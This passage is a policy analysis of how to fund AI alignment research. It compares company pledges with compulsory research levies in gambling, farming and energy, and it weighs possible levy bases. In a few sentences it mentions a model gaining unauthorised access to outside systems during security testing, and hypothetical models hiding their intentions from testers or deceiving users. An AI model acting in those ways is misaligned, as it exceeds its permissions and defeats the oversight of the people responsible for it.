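Anthropic has yet to disclose the baseline or explain how it will count those rises, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The board could choose to add nothing, but the counting method could greatly change how much it is able to add. Suppose Anthropic's value reaches four times the baseline. If every increase equal to half the baseline counts, the company will have passed six thresholds and the board could add 12% of the company's shares. If each threshold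 is 50% above the previous one, the company will have passed only three and the board could add 6%.

The fund may not pay for alignment research at all. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company keeps safety research in-house because that research has commercial as well as public value, and that the fund will let the company pursue its mission in other ways, such as helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic might still support outside alignment researchers, but it has not promised to.

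Anthropic will also keep control of the money, because the fund will be a limited liability company that it owns, not a charity. Private foundations in the United States must distribute at least 5% of their endowment's value each year, but a limited liability company does not have to and can disclose less. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Boston 25 News that the announcement was more a statement of intent than an act. Anthropic has one incentive to follow through, because it can claim a tax deduction only after it moves shares to a public charity. It says it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

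### How the commitments compare

The table also includes an accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. An opinion article in Common Dreams criticises the accord as voluntary and nonbinding. The Associated Press reported that the accord's terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of those terms would require a company to spend money on alignment research.

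| Pledge or call | Quantity | Share of what | By when | Who checks | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute promise, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | July 2027 | Nobody outside OpenAI | No penalty |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Just over $10M | Fixed sum | No date | Anyone can see the list of grantees | No penalty |
| Call by Bengio, Hinton and others, 2023 | At least one third | AI research and development budgets | No date | Nobody | No penalty |
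| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | $25B | Fixed sum, with no set share for alignment | No date | Tax filings show total grants | No penalty |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, 2026 | $7.5M | Fixed sum, all for alignment | 2026 grant round | The fund that receives it | No penalty |
| White House accord, 2026 | No reported research sum | Not applicable | Not applicable | Outside auditors, for safety controls | No legal penalty |
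| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 2026 | 5% | Anthropic's shares, with no set share for alignment | No date | Anthropic | No penalty |
| LessWrong compute proposal, 2026 | 25% | Company compute | At a set capability level | Would need an auditor who can see compute records | No penalty unless companies accept one |

The most definite commitments are also the smallest. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project has a fixed amount, a purpose and a recipient that can confirm payment. The AI Safety Fund's results are public, although its timetable was loose. The commitments worth billions let the donor decide when to spend the money and whether any of it goes to alignment.

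The only sanction for breaking one of these promises is bad publicity, which works only if someone finds out. In OpenAI's case, that depended on people who feared losing their jobs or shares. Departing employees had to sign agreements that allowed the company to cancel their shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never enforced this term and would change it. But a system that relies on leaks will still miss some broken promises.

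Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* uses OpenAI's abandoned compute project to argue for rewarding companies instead. It proposes a 25% tax credit for safety research, available to companies that spend more than in the previous year and publish the results. Tax officials would check the claims, so companies would have a reason to keep proper accounts. But the credit would cover eight areas, including data privacy and fairness, so a company could earn it without doing any more alignment research.

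### The pledges as a share of revenue

Comparing the cash pledges with company revenue puts them on the same scale as a levy, even where the donor would pay from shares. The OpenAI rows below use the estimate of $35 billion for 2026. The Anthropic row uses the company's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. For the AI Safety Fund, the comparison is with the combined 2023 revenue of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft, which was more than $500 billion.

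| Pledge | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Just over $10M, including philanthropic money | About 0.002% of Alphabet's and Microsoft's revenue for one year |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | $7.5M | 0.02% of one year's revenue |
| OpenAI Foundation's target for its first year | At least $1B, for all causes | About 3% of one year's revenue |
| OpenAI Foundation's full commitment | $25B, for all causes | 71% of one year's revenue, or 7% a year if spread over ten years |
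| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $50B in shares, for all causes | About three times six months' revenue |

OpenAI earns $7.5 million in less than two hours, and a 1% levy on its 2026 revenue would raise about 47 times as much. The larger pledges exceed what such a levy would raise in one year, but they cover every cause the donors support and can lose value before the donors spend the money. Anthropic's $50 billion is investors' valuation of the shares, and the fund could not sell them all quickly without lowering their price.

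These figures leave out what companies spend on their own alignment teams, which is probably their largest contribution. The rough outside estimate of that spending for 2025 is $400–700 million, far more than they have given to outside alignment researchers. The companies have made no lasting public promise to keep that spending at any particular level.

### The case for relying on voluntary funding

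Companies can give money before a legislature agrees on a bill. OpenAI added its $7.5 million to a grant round already under way. Its foundation went from making $41 million in grants in one year to approving $1 billion in eight months. Speed is valuable when models change every few months, though voluntary funding can also be slow, as it was in the AI Safety Fund's second round.

Companies also have expertise and equipment that outsiders lack. OpenAI argues that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes a powerful model deceptive may have to train such a model several times. Levy money could pay for the computing power, but a company would still have to provide access to its unreleased models. Company fellowships meet some of these needs. Anthropic's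 fellows receive money, mentoring and computing power, and usually publish their results, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026), which describes a similar programme at OpenAI.

This argument is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. OpenAI itself says that companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that independent teams should pursue theories that may not fit any company's plans. If today's methods stop working on more capable models, this independent research could become more important than anything the companies are doing now. A company that funds it voluntarily can still avoid questions whose answers might embarrass it or delay a product. This is a familiar problem with gambling companies' voluntary funding of research on gambling harm.

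Voluntary funding could also be larger than a levy. A 1% levy on OpenAI's 2026 revenue, and on Anthropic's at its first-half pace, would raise about $680 million a year, or more if Anthropic's sales grew in the second half. Philanthropies alone expect to give roughly $1.75 billion to AI safety, broadly defined, in 2026. AI company shares could add much more. The OpenAI Foundation could match a 1% levy on OpenAI's 2026 revenue by spending its $25 billion evenly over ten years and giving 14% of it to alignment. Anthropic's fund could match a 1% levy on Anthropic by spending 5% of its roughly $50 billion each year and giving about 13% of that to alignment.

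The required share would rise with OpenAI's revenue. If that revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027, a 1% levy would raise $1.05 billion, and the foundation would have to give alignment research 42% of its annual spending to match that. CNA reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, so the company's own research budget will be under pressure. The foundation could make a levy on OpenAI much less necessary by publishing how much it will give to alignment research each year and letting an outside auditor check the figure.

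## Learning from research levies in other industries

Until April 2025, British gambling companies decided how much to give to research on gambling harm, much as AI companies now decide how much to spend on alignment. The government then replaced their donations with a compulsory levy. Australian farmers and American energy companies have paid into similar schemes, some for decades, and two of the American schemes show how a levy can fail.

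### The British gambling levy

Under the old system, the Gambling Commission required every operator to donate each year to organisations that studied, prevented or treated gambling harm, but it had no power to set the amount. Some companies gave "as little as £1 a year", according to Drink and Drugs News' *Government confirms compulsory levy for gambling operators*. The four largest operators, which had promised 1% of their gross gambling yield (what customers stake minus what they win), supplied the vast majority of the donations.

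The donations grew a great deal. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion article by a supporter of reform, puts funding for research, education and treatment at about £6 million a year in 2013. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) reports that operators gave about £47 million in 2022/23 to GambleAware, the charity that distributed most of the money.

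Complaints about who controlled the money continued after funding increased. Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling minister says levy board will prevent conflicts of interest* reported that Sam Chamberlain, a psychiatrist at the University of Southampton, objected to the industry "giving cash to one massive charity" that then passed it to everyone else. GambleAware denied that the industry influenced it. In SBC News' *GambleAware defends legacy against inaccuracies of Select Committee* (2025), its chief executive, Zoë Osmond, accused a parliamentary committee of making "unsubstantiated claims" about its independence. The government said, more cautiously, that there was a perception that the industry had too much influence over where the money went, and that this was eroding trust. GambleAware had campaigned for a compulsory system for years.

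The levy charges online operators 1.1% of the previous year's gross gambling yield. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, bingo halls 0.2% and family arcades 0.1%. Online operators pay more because some of their products have higher rates of problem gambling and because casinos and shops cost more to run. New Zealand links payment to harm more directly by basing each sector's rate partly on how many people seek help for problems with its products.

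The government wanted £90–100 million a year, a target it based on the cost of comparable services in other areas of health. It admitted it had too little evidence to calculate how much money was needed or how much harm a given project would prevent. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, subject to final checks, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2025). That is about 0.7% of the industry's yield, which the Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms* gives as £16.4 billion.

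| | Voluntary system | Levy, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the amount | Each company | The government |
| Total | About £47M to GambleAware in 2022/23 | Just under £120M |
| Research | About £9M from GambleAware in 2022/23 | £22.1M |
| Prevention | About £20M from GambleAware in 2023 | 30% of the total |
| Treatment | About £25M from GambleAware in 2022/23 | 50% of the total |
| Who chose the projects | Mainly GambleAware | Public research funders, health bodies and governments |

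The levy replaced the donations, so only the difference between the two columns is new money, which for research is about £13 million a year. The comparison is approximate because the old system also had smaller sources of research money, including payments from companies that had broken gambling rules.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, controls most of the research money, and the Gambling Commission spends the rest. A board of government departments oversees the whole levy. The gambling industry has "no say" over the spending, according to a UK government press release.

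By the time the new national research centre opened, the research money had paid for the centre, 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships and four policy fellows, according to Innovate UK's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. In September 2026, about 17 months after the levy began, UKRI opened an £18 million competition for projects of up to £2 million each (*Gambling harms research grants*). Much of this spending builds up the very small field of gambling research, for which Britain's research councils awarded only about £3 million between 2019 and 2024. The government concluded that a shortage of money wasn't the main reason the field was small. Few academics wanted to work on a low-status subject, and a small group of researchers produced most of the British studies.

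The dispute over independence continued after the payments became compulsory. A group of public health researchers warned in 2025 that weak conflict-of-interest rules would lead to more harm, according to Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy could have conflict*. The campaigner Will Prochaska said that UKRI's research themes and its initial conflict-of-interest policy "could have been written by the gambling industry". UKRI replied, in Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*, that its programme would study both individual and structural causes of harm. An industry can benefit from the choice of research questions even if no results are altered, because a study of why some people can't stop gambling tends to support better treatment, while a study of how companies design slot machines could support a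 ban.

UKRI restricts work with gambling companies, but a 2025 call allowed exceptions if the public benefit clearly outweighed the risk and UKRI approved the arrangement beforehand. Researchers must also declare shares, memberships and personal connections on a UKRI (2026) form. UKRI states in *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* that the new centre is free from industry involvement.

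The handover caused more immediate trouble. GambleAware closed on March 31, 2026, the day before the new arrangements for prevention and treatment began. Its last chief executive, Anna Hargrave, warned Parliament that the new funders had made decisions late, nobody was in charge of the whole system and there was no national strategy. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026) adds that the charity paid out £8.3 million in its final year to keep services stable during the delays. GambleAware was losing its role and so had reason to criticise its replacements, but the government recognised the problem too. The *Gambling Levy Transition Fund*, from DCMS, the department responsible for gambling, offered three months of emergency grants to organisations that had relied on the old donations and failed to win levy money.

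LabourList complains that officials rejected funding applications from newer, independent charities on vague grounds of eligibility or due diligence, but approved older charities that had built up large reserves from years of industry donations. If that is right, a check meant to protect public money favoured the organisations that the industry had chosen to support. By November 2026 the government's public health office had provisionally allocated £39.7 million to 40 organisations for prevention (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*).

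Nobody can yet say whether the levy has reduced gambling harm. The government expects to complete its first formal review by 2030.

### Australia's rural research levies

Australian farmers pay levies on what they produce, at rates that differ by commodity. In 2013–14 there were 99 levies on 74 commodities, according to an Australian Parliament report. Producers paid A$467 million that year, and the government added A$238 million to match eligible research spending. Part of the producers' money went to animal health, plant health and residue testing. Levies have since grown to A$573.2 million, within total annual spending of about A$1.3 billion, according to AFDJ's *Grower levies of $573.2 million form part of $1.3 billion*.

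Australia's rural research levies go to 15 Rural Research and Development Corporations, which the government and rural industries began setting up in 1989. The corporations set priorities together with the government and hire universities, public agencies and private firms to do the research. The Australian Department of Agriculture justifies making the levies compulsory by pointing out that most farms are small family businesses with little incentive or capacity to pay for research alone. For example, a farmer who grows one ten-thousandth of the country's wheat would gain about A$100 from research worth A$1 million to all wheat growers.

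The government matches research spending dollar for dollar, generally up to 0.5% of the value of an industry's output. LittleSis' *AgriFutures Australia* gives the same cap. Matching makes a levy more attractive to the people who pay it, because each dollar they contribute buys two dollars of research until they reach the cap.

The corporations claim high returns. The Yorke Peninsula Country Times' *R&D delivers eightfold return* describes a 2024 report by ABARES, the Australian government's agricultural economics bureau, which found that every dollar the corporations invested returned almost $8 to producers over ten years. ACIL Allen's *Valuing the impacts of agricultural research and development investments* cites a combined analysis of investments made between 2014 and 2019, which found $4.40 of benefits per dollar over 30 years. The longer period should capture more benefits, so the lower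 figure must reflect differences in method or in the investments counted.

These estimates deserve some caution. The corporations began commissioning more evaluations after the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, pointed out the lack of evidence that their spending paid off. AUSVEG's *Benefit Cost Analysis*, for example, describes an evaluation of selected vegetable projects. If the people choosing the projects favour well-known successes, the average return will be too high. A high return also doesn't prove that the levy produced the benefits, because farmers or seed companies might have paid for some of the best projects without it.

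The Productivity Commission's main concern was how much the government was paying. Ninti One's *Rural Research and Development Corporations inquiry report* cites the commission's finding that the government paid a little under A$220 million of the nearly A$490 million that the corporations spent in 2008–09. In *Rural Research and Development Corporations* (2011), the commission recommended keeping the levies but halving the cap on the government's matching contributions over ten years. The government would then add 20 cents for each industry dollar above the cap.

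If an industry produces A$1 billion a year and its farmers pay A$5 million for research, the government would add another A$5 million under the existing rules. Under the commission's proposal, the government would match only the first A$2.5 million and add 20 cents for each dollar above that, contributing A$3 million in total. The commission also wanted a new, government-funded corporation for broader rural research, so that most of the other research corporations could concentrate on what their own industries needed. The government kept its matching contributions, according to Government Career's *Rural Research & Development Corporations funding to continue*.

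People disagree about who levy-funded research should benefit. Simpson and Dargusch describe the balance of public and private benefit as central to how agricultural research corporations are funded. Farmers accept a levy more readily when it funds research into better wheat, but they have less reason to pay for research on how farming pollutes other people's rivers.

### The Electric Power Research Institute

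In the early 1970s, a US Senate proposal would have taxed electricity to pay for federally run research. Electricity companies created the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) as an alternative, according to EPRI (1981). EPRI's *Research Highlights by the Decade* gives a gentler account, in which Congress, state governments and energy companies all recognised the need for independent, collaborative research.

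No law required companies to join EPRI, and none set a contribution rate. By 1981 it nevertheless had 650 sponsors, with about 70% of the country's generating capacity, and a $270 million programme for the following year. That is roughly $900 million at today's prices, more than a 1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise at the 2026 revenue levels used earlier. The utilities supported EPRI, and the government did not run it. Its six technical divisions covered nuclear power, coal, advanced power systems, electrical systems, energy management, and energy analysis and the environment.

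The obvious weakness was that companies with about 30% of generating capacity did not sponsor EPRI but could still benefit when its research led to safer reactors or cleaner coal plants. Membership has since grown to represent about 90% of US electric utility revenue, according to EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute*, though revenue share isn't directly comparable with capacity share.

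EPRI is the best evidence here that companies can fund research on a large scale without a levy. But the threat of a tax helped create it, and most electricity companies then were local monopolies. A company in Ohio lost no customers when one in Texas used the same research, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers.

### The Gas Research Institute

American gas companies had a scheme closer to a true levy. Interstate pipelines collected a surcharge from their customers and passed it to the Gas Research Institute, to which most of them belonged. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the pipelines, had to approve the arrangement.

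Some of the cost fell on households. Two state agencies that represented household consumers argued that the surcharge treated households unfairly, but a federal appeals court denied their petitions in an opinion by Judge Silberman.

Opposition to the surcharge itself was harder to overcome. In 1997 FERC proposed a permanent surcharge for the institute's core programmes, which it thought benefited gas consumers in general, but opponents forced a compromise, described in Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement*. The industry would pay $164 million in 1998, $132 million in 1999 and $98 million in 2000. From 2001 it would fund only core projects, with at most $70 million that year and $60 million in each of the next three.

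The surcharge had one part based on the amount of gas shipped and another based on the pipeline capacity a customer reserved. Pipelines could discount both parts. A monopoly pipeline could charge the full amount without losing customers, but regulators were opening the gas market to competition, and pipelines with rivals might have to discount the surcharge to keep large customers. This made the institute's income less secure.

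The settlement included a voluntary alternative. One pipeline company, Columbia, agreed to let customers tick a box on their bills to give extra money from January 1999, according to a FERC notice. This evidently didn't make up for the declining surcharge. In 2004 the Gas Technology Institute, the successor organisation, asked for five more years of compulsory funding. The American Gas Association and the US Department of Transportation supported the request, according to *GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004). But when FERC considered the application, it noted that under the settlement the surcharge would "in no event" continue beyond December 31, 2004, and the surcharge ended on schedule.

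### The Nuclear Waste Fund

The US Nuclear Waste Fund is a useful warning about earmarking, although it was created to build a disposal site and research was only part of the task. Under a 1982 law, companies with nuclear power plants paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards permanent disposal of their waste. A large reactor that produced 8 billion kilowatt-hours in a year would owe $8 million. The fee raised roughly $750 million a year across the industry until 2014, when the government stopped collecting it after losing a court case.

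The money was meant for a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but Congress had to approve the spending each year. Nevada's politicians fought the project, and the federal government abandoned work on the site around 2010. The fund held nearly $38 billion in 2018, according to RadWaste Monitor's *DOE Pledges Annual Summary of Nuclear Waste Fund Finances* (2018). Although nobody was paying the fee, investment income had raised the balance to about $51.4 billion by the end of the 2025 financial year.

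That year the government drew only $11.7 million from the fund, according to the Department of Energy. It spent $7.6 million on programme support and $4.1 million on a board that reviews the technical work. The total was about 0.02% of the fund's balance.

The fund's accounts seem to be in reasonable order. The accounting firm KPMG examined its 2025 financial statements and made no formal recommendations (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2025). But financial auditors check whether a fund has recorded its money correctly, not whether it has achieved its purpose, and this one has no repository after more than 40 years.

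### Why some schemes lasted

| Scheme | Who gains from the work | Who controls the spending | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British gambling levy | Mainly gamblers and their families | Public bodies | Started in 2025, with a review due by 2030 |
| Australian rural levies | Mainly farmers | Corporations that farmers and the government fund together | Still running |
| Electric Power Research Institute | Electricity companies and their customers | The institute | Still running, with voluntary members |
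| Gas Research Institute | Gas companies and their customers | The institute, subject to FERC's approval | Surcharge ended in 2004 |
| Nuclear Waste Fund | Nuclear plant owners and people living near stored waste | Congress | No repository, and about $51.4 billion unspent |

The two long-running schemes give payers research they can use and some influence over what it covers. This influence helps explain why farmers tolerate the Australian levies, but it would be harder to defend in a scheme meant to find faults in the payers' products. Britain instead excluded gambling companies from spending decisions and relied on the law to make them pay.

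A levy can fail even if the companies paying it support its purpose. Nuclear companies strongly wanted somewhere to send their waste and still didn't get it. The decisive difference was that Australia gave its levy money to corporations whose main job was to spend it on research, while Congress kept control of the Nuclear Waste Fund and could block the project every year. If Congress had to release AI levy money each year, a large balance could build up while researchers waited for grants.

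The gas surcharge needed renewed approval just as competition was making customers less willing to pay, and its supporters failed to get it renewed. A levy without an end date doesn't have to be renewed, but it may keep collecting money after it is no longer needed. Under Britain's compromise, the government must review the levy within five years, but payments don't stop automatically.

Britain's experience also suggests keeping old funders in place until new ones are ready. If philanthropies stopped funding alignment research as soon as a levy passed, and the public funder then took a year to choose its first projects, the field could lose staff even if the levy eventually provided more money than the philanthropies had.

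### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Australian officials processed 50,531 levy returns in 2013–14. An AI levy would need only a handful because there are so few frontier AI companies. That would make it cheap to collect, but the reason for compelling farmers to pay applies less strongly to so few companies. A company with 40% of the AI market might recover 40% of the industry's benefit from a piece of research, thousands of times the share a typical wheat grower could expect. A small group of companies can also negotiate more easily than EPRI's 650 sponsors could.

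Having few payers also gives each one more power over the levy. A company that supplied half of an AI levy could threaten it by moving abroad or hiring lobbyists, which no single wheat grower can do to the Australian levy. The programme would also lose half its income if that company failed. The gambling industry is a closer comparison, because four companies supplied most of its donations. When the government first proposed to treat those four differently from other companies, they objected that this would punish them for having given more in the past. The government dropped the idea, partly because mergers could quickly make the category out of date.

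AI revenue also changes much faster than gambling revenue. Britain's gambling levy raised about 20% more than the top of the government's forecast range, even though the industry is mature. A forecast for an AI levy could be wrong by several hundred per cent. Britain avoids relying on forecasts for companies' bills by charging them on the previous year's yield. Under the same rule, a 1% levy would have charged Anthropic $46 million in 2026, based on its 2025 revenue. At the pace of its first six months, Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be $32.6 billion, so the levy would take only about 0.14% of that year's revenue. If its revenue later fell by half, the levy would take 2% of current revenue when the company was short of money. The designers of an AI levy will have to choose between a simple bill and one that tracks current revenue.

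The most important difference is that alignment research can go against the payers' interests. Better crops and cheaper electricity make the payers richer. Some alignment research does the same for AI companies, but a researcher might also find that a profitable model hides its intentions from its testers, and a regulator might then stop the company from selling it. Gambling research creates the same conflict, since evidence that a product is addictive could lead to stricter rules.

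Britain could keep the gambling industry at a distance because researchers can learn a lot about gambling by interviewing gamblers and studying their health records. Alignment researchers often need a company's own models and engineers. UKRI's policy of approving exceptions in advance would be easier to copy than a complete ban on industry involvement, but for AI the exceptions could cover much of the most important work. Many experienced alignment researchers have also worked for the companies or own their shares. A strict conflict-of-interest rule could therefore exclude people the programme needs, while a weak one could bring back the distrust that Britain's levy was supposed to end.

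## Choosing what to charge, how much and whom

Several existing bills and proposals would charge AI companies, and the designer of an alignment levy could borrow from them. They differ in what they charge for and in how they treat awkward cases, such as models that a company gives away.

### Existing proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% federal tax on the revenue companies earn from the use of their models. He said the money could be "redistributed in some way" and admitted that the tax was against his own economic interest (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

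A bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026 starts at the same rate. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would initially pay 3% of their AI revenue or 2% of the value of their tokens, whichever was higher, and both rates would rise with unemployment. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and many companies bill customers by the token. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing and child care. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* includes scientific research among those areas, so a university might be able to win a grant to hire alignment researchers, though it would have to compete with every other project that creates jobs.

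Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take shares instead of cash. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make each large AI company issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another 1 billion, and an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. A public fund would hold the government's shares, and Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment.

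| Who proposes it | Charge | What it would fund |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 3% of revenue from model use | Redistribution |
| Casar | At first, 3% of AI revenue or 2% of token value | Public jobs |
| Sanders | Half of each large AI company's shares | Payments to the public and public services |
| Senator Ron Wyden | A share of data centre operators' receipts | Mainly help for people whom AI harms economically |
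| Representative Andrea Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of data centre electricity | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure |
| Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral | A share of AI providers' revenue in Europe | European culture |
| Koivula and Tlaie | 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI | Independent assessments of AI models |

None of the seven proposals reserves money for alignment research. The one closest to an alignment levy is also the smallest. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading companies each put about $10–50 million into a shared fund, depending on how much they invest. The companies would pay through an industry arrangement, not a tax, and the money would fund people who test models. Testers might discover that a model deceives its users, but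 somebody else would have to work out how to prevent it.

### Choosing the levy base

The levy base is the quantity to which the rate applies. Revenue is the easiest base to check, because companies already record it and auditors examine their accounts. But companies have some freedom in how they count it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated their revenue differently. A levy law would therefore need its own definition of revenue.

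Companies already track tokens for billing, but each company defines its own tokens, as *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) points out. The same question could produce different counts in ChatGPT and Claude, and a company could change its definition to reduce its levy. It could also leave out tokens that customers never see, such as those in a model's hidden reasoning, a problem raised in Paper Notes' *Token Taxes*.

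Falling prices make a fixed charge per token even harder to set. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens is 1% of the price when a million tokens cost $10, but 10% when they cost $1. Casar's bill avoids this by taxing the tokens' market value. A company would owe 2% of that value or 3% of its revenue, whichever is higher. For a company that sells most of its tokens at market prices, the two amounts being taxed are nearly the same, so the revenue tax would be higher. The token tax would be higher only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the company's revenue. A company with $4 billion of revenue that processed tokens worth $9 billion, many of them for free users, would owe $180 million instead of $120 million. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said that using the higher figure would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining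 tokens.

A charge on capital spending would rise as companies built more computing power, even if they had nothing to sell yet. But many AI companies rent their computers, so much of the charge would fall on their suppliers. Anthropic, for example, has contracts worth roughly $637 billion with suppliers such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). These suppliers might pass the cost on to Anthropic, but they also own data centres unrelated to frontier AI.

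Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is more closely related to what the model can do. A common rule of thumb estimates it as

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Sanders's bill uses 10²⁵ as a threshold for deciding which model developers to tax, and the government would adjust it every year as training methods improved. To charge for each calculation, officials would need access to the company's training records. A company could also use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which might then be more dangerous than its own training compute suggested.

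A company without cash can still pay in shares. Wamhoff and colleagues cite an estimate that Sanders's fund would start with about $7 trillion, so Congress could spend $350 billion a year, and less than 0.3% of that would provide $1 billion for alignment research. But the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects dividends to supply the cash, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Anthropic says it doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future.

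| Levy base | How an outsider could check it | How a company could reduce its bill | Fit with the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Audited accounts | Sell AI as part of a larger product | Follows paid use but misses unreleased models |
| Tokens | Inspection of the company's systems | Redefine tokens or hide some | Follows use, including free use |
| Capital spending | Audited accounts | Rent computers instead of buying them | Follows growth in computing power, including power for other products |
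| Training compute | Inspection of training records | Under-report, or train small models on a large model's answers | Closest to what new models can do |
| Equity | Share register | Move the AI business into another company | Follows investors' hopes of profit |

Revenue is the best main base for a levy that has to start soon, because tax authorities could use companies' existing accounts. Its biggest drawback is that a company with a dangerous model but no customers would pay nothing.

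### Hard cases for a revenue levy

**AI inside a larger company.** When Google's AI answers a search question and Google sells an advertisement beside it, no customer pays for the AI. Sanders's bill would require such a company to separate its AI business from the rest. A less drastic rule would assign a price to the free answers. Suppose Google's models produced 5 quadrillion tokens for its own products in a year, and Google sold similar tokens to outside customers at $2 per million. The levy would count those tokens as $10 billion of revenue, and at 1% Google would owe $100 million. The law would have to use the price customers actually pay, since Google could publish a low list price. For a company with no outside customers, officials could use its rivals' prices. Casar's bill deals with part of this problem by counting sales between related companies, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work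 Protection Act*.

**Resale through cloud companies.** Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude, and Amazon keeps $20 and gives Anthropic $80. A levy on both companies' receipts would tax $180, although the customer spent only $100. If the customer is a software company that builds Claude into its own product, a levy on revenue from that product would tax the same AI again.

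Brookings' *The future of tax policy* recommends charging final users and exempting sales between businesses, so that taxes don't pile up in this way. That would work badly for an alignment levy, because businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue (Blake 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). Instead, the law could charge the developer once, on the full price that the first customer outside the developer and its resellers pays. In the example, Anthropic would owe 1% of $100 whether its accounts showed $80 or $100, and neither Amazon nor the software company would owe anything.

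**Open-weight models.** A developer can publish a model's parameters for anyone to download and run, and may earn nothing from those users. Under Casar's bill, a company that ran such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. This suits a tax concerned with jobs, but the charge would not depend on how dangerous the model was, and officials would have to establish why each company cut its payroll. An alignment levy could instead charge large firms that sell access to open-weight models. Companies that ran the models on their own computers would not pay, but including them all would raise the number of payers from a handful to thousands.

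Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security testing. A levy on revenue would not cover such testing, or the use of a model to develop its successor, because neither brings in revenue. Casar's office describes the token tax as covering tokens that companies sell, but PRIA describes it as covering tokens that they process, which would include internal use.

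A minimum charge based on computing costs would deal with internal use more simply. A company might owe 1% of its revenue or 0.5% of its computing costs, whichever was higher. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 as $8.9 billion. Anthropic's minimum would have been about $45 million, so it would have paid the $163 million due on its revenue instead. A laboratory that spent $10 billion on compute and had no customers would owe $50 million instead of nothing.

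A levy on American companies alone would give foreign rivals an advantage. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* describes Mensch's proposal, which covers everyone who sells or operates AI models commercially in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. A US levy could likewise apply to all sales to American customers, wherever the developer is based. The government would struggle to collect from a foreign company with no American office, so it might have to make large business customers pay the levy instead.

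This rule would leave out American companies' sales abroad. If 40% of their revenue came from other countries, a levy that would otherwise raise $1 billion would raise $600 million. Those countries could then charge their own levies on sales to their customers and pay for alignment research too.

### How much different rates would raise

In the summer and autumn of 2026, news reports citing unnamed sources put Anthropic's run rate at about $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. OpenAI has since revised its figure to about $50 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment, according to Blake. This revision alone would have reduced the proceeds of a 1% levy on OpenAI's run rate by $200 million.

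Revenue already earned is a safer guide. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, although the OpenAI figure also came from an unnamed source. Four quarters at that pace would bring the two companies a combined $108 billion. Their 2026 revenue will be lower, because both started the year with much smaller sales. If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, and OpenAI's forecasts imply about $35 billion.

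| Annual revenue of the two companies | 0.1% levy | 1% levy | 3% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
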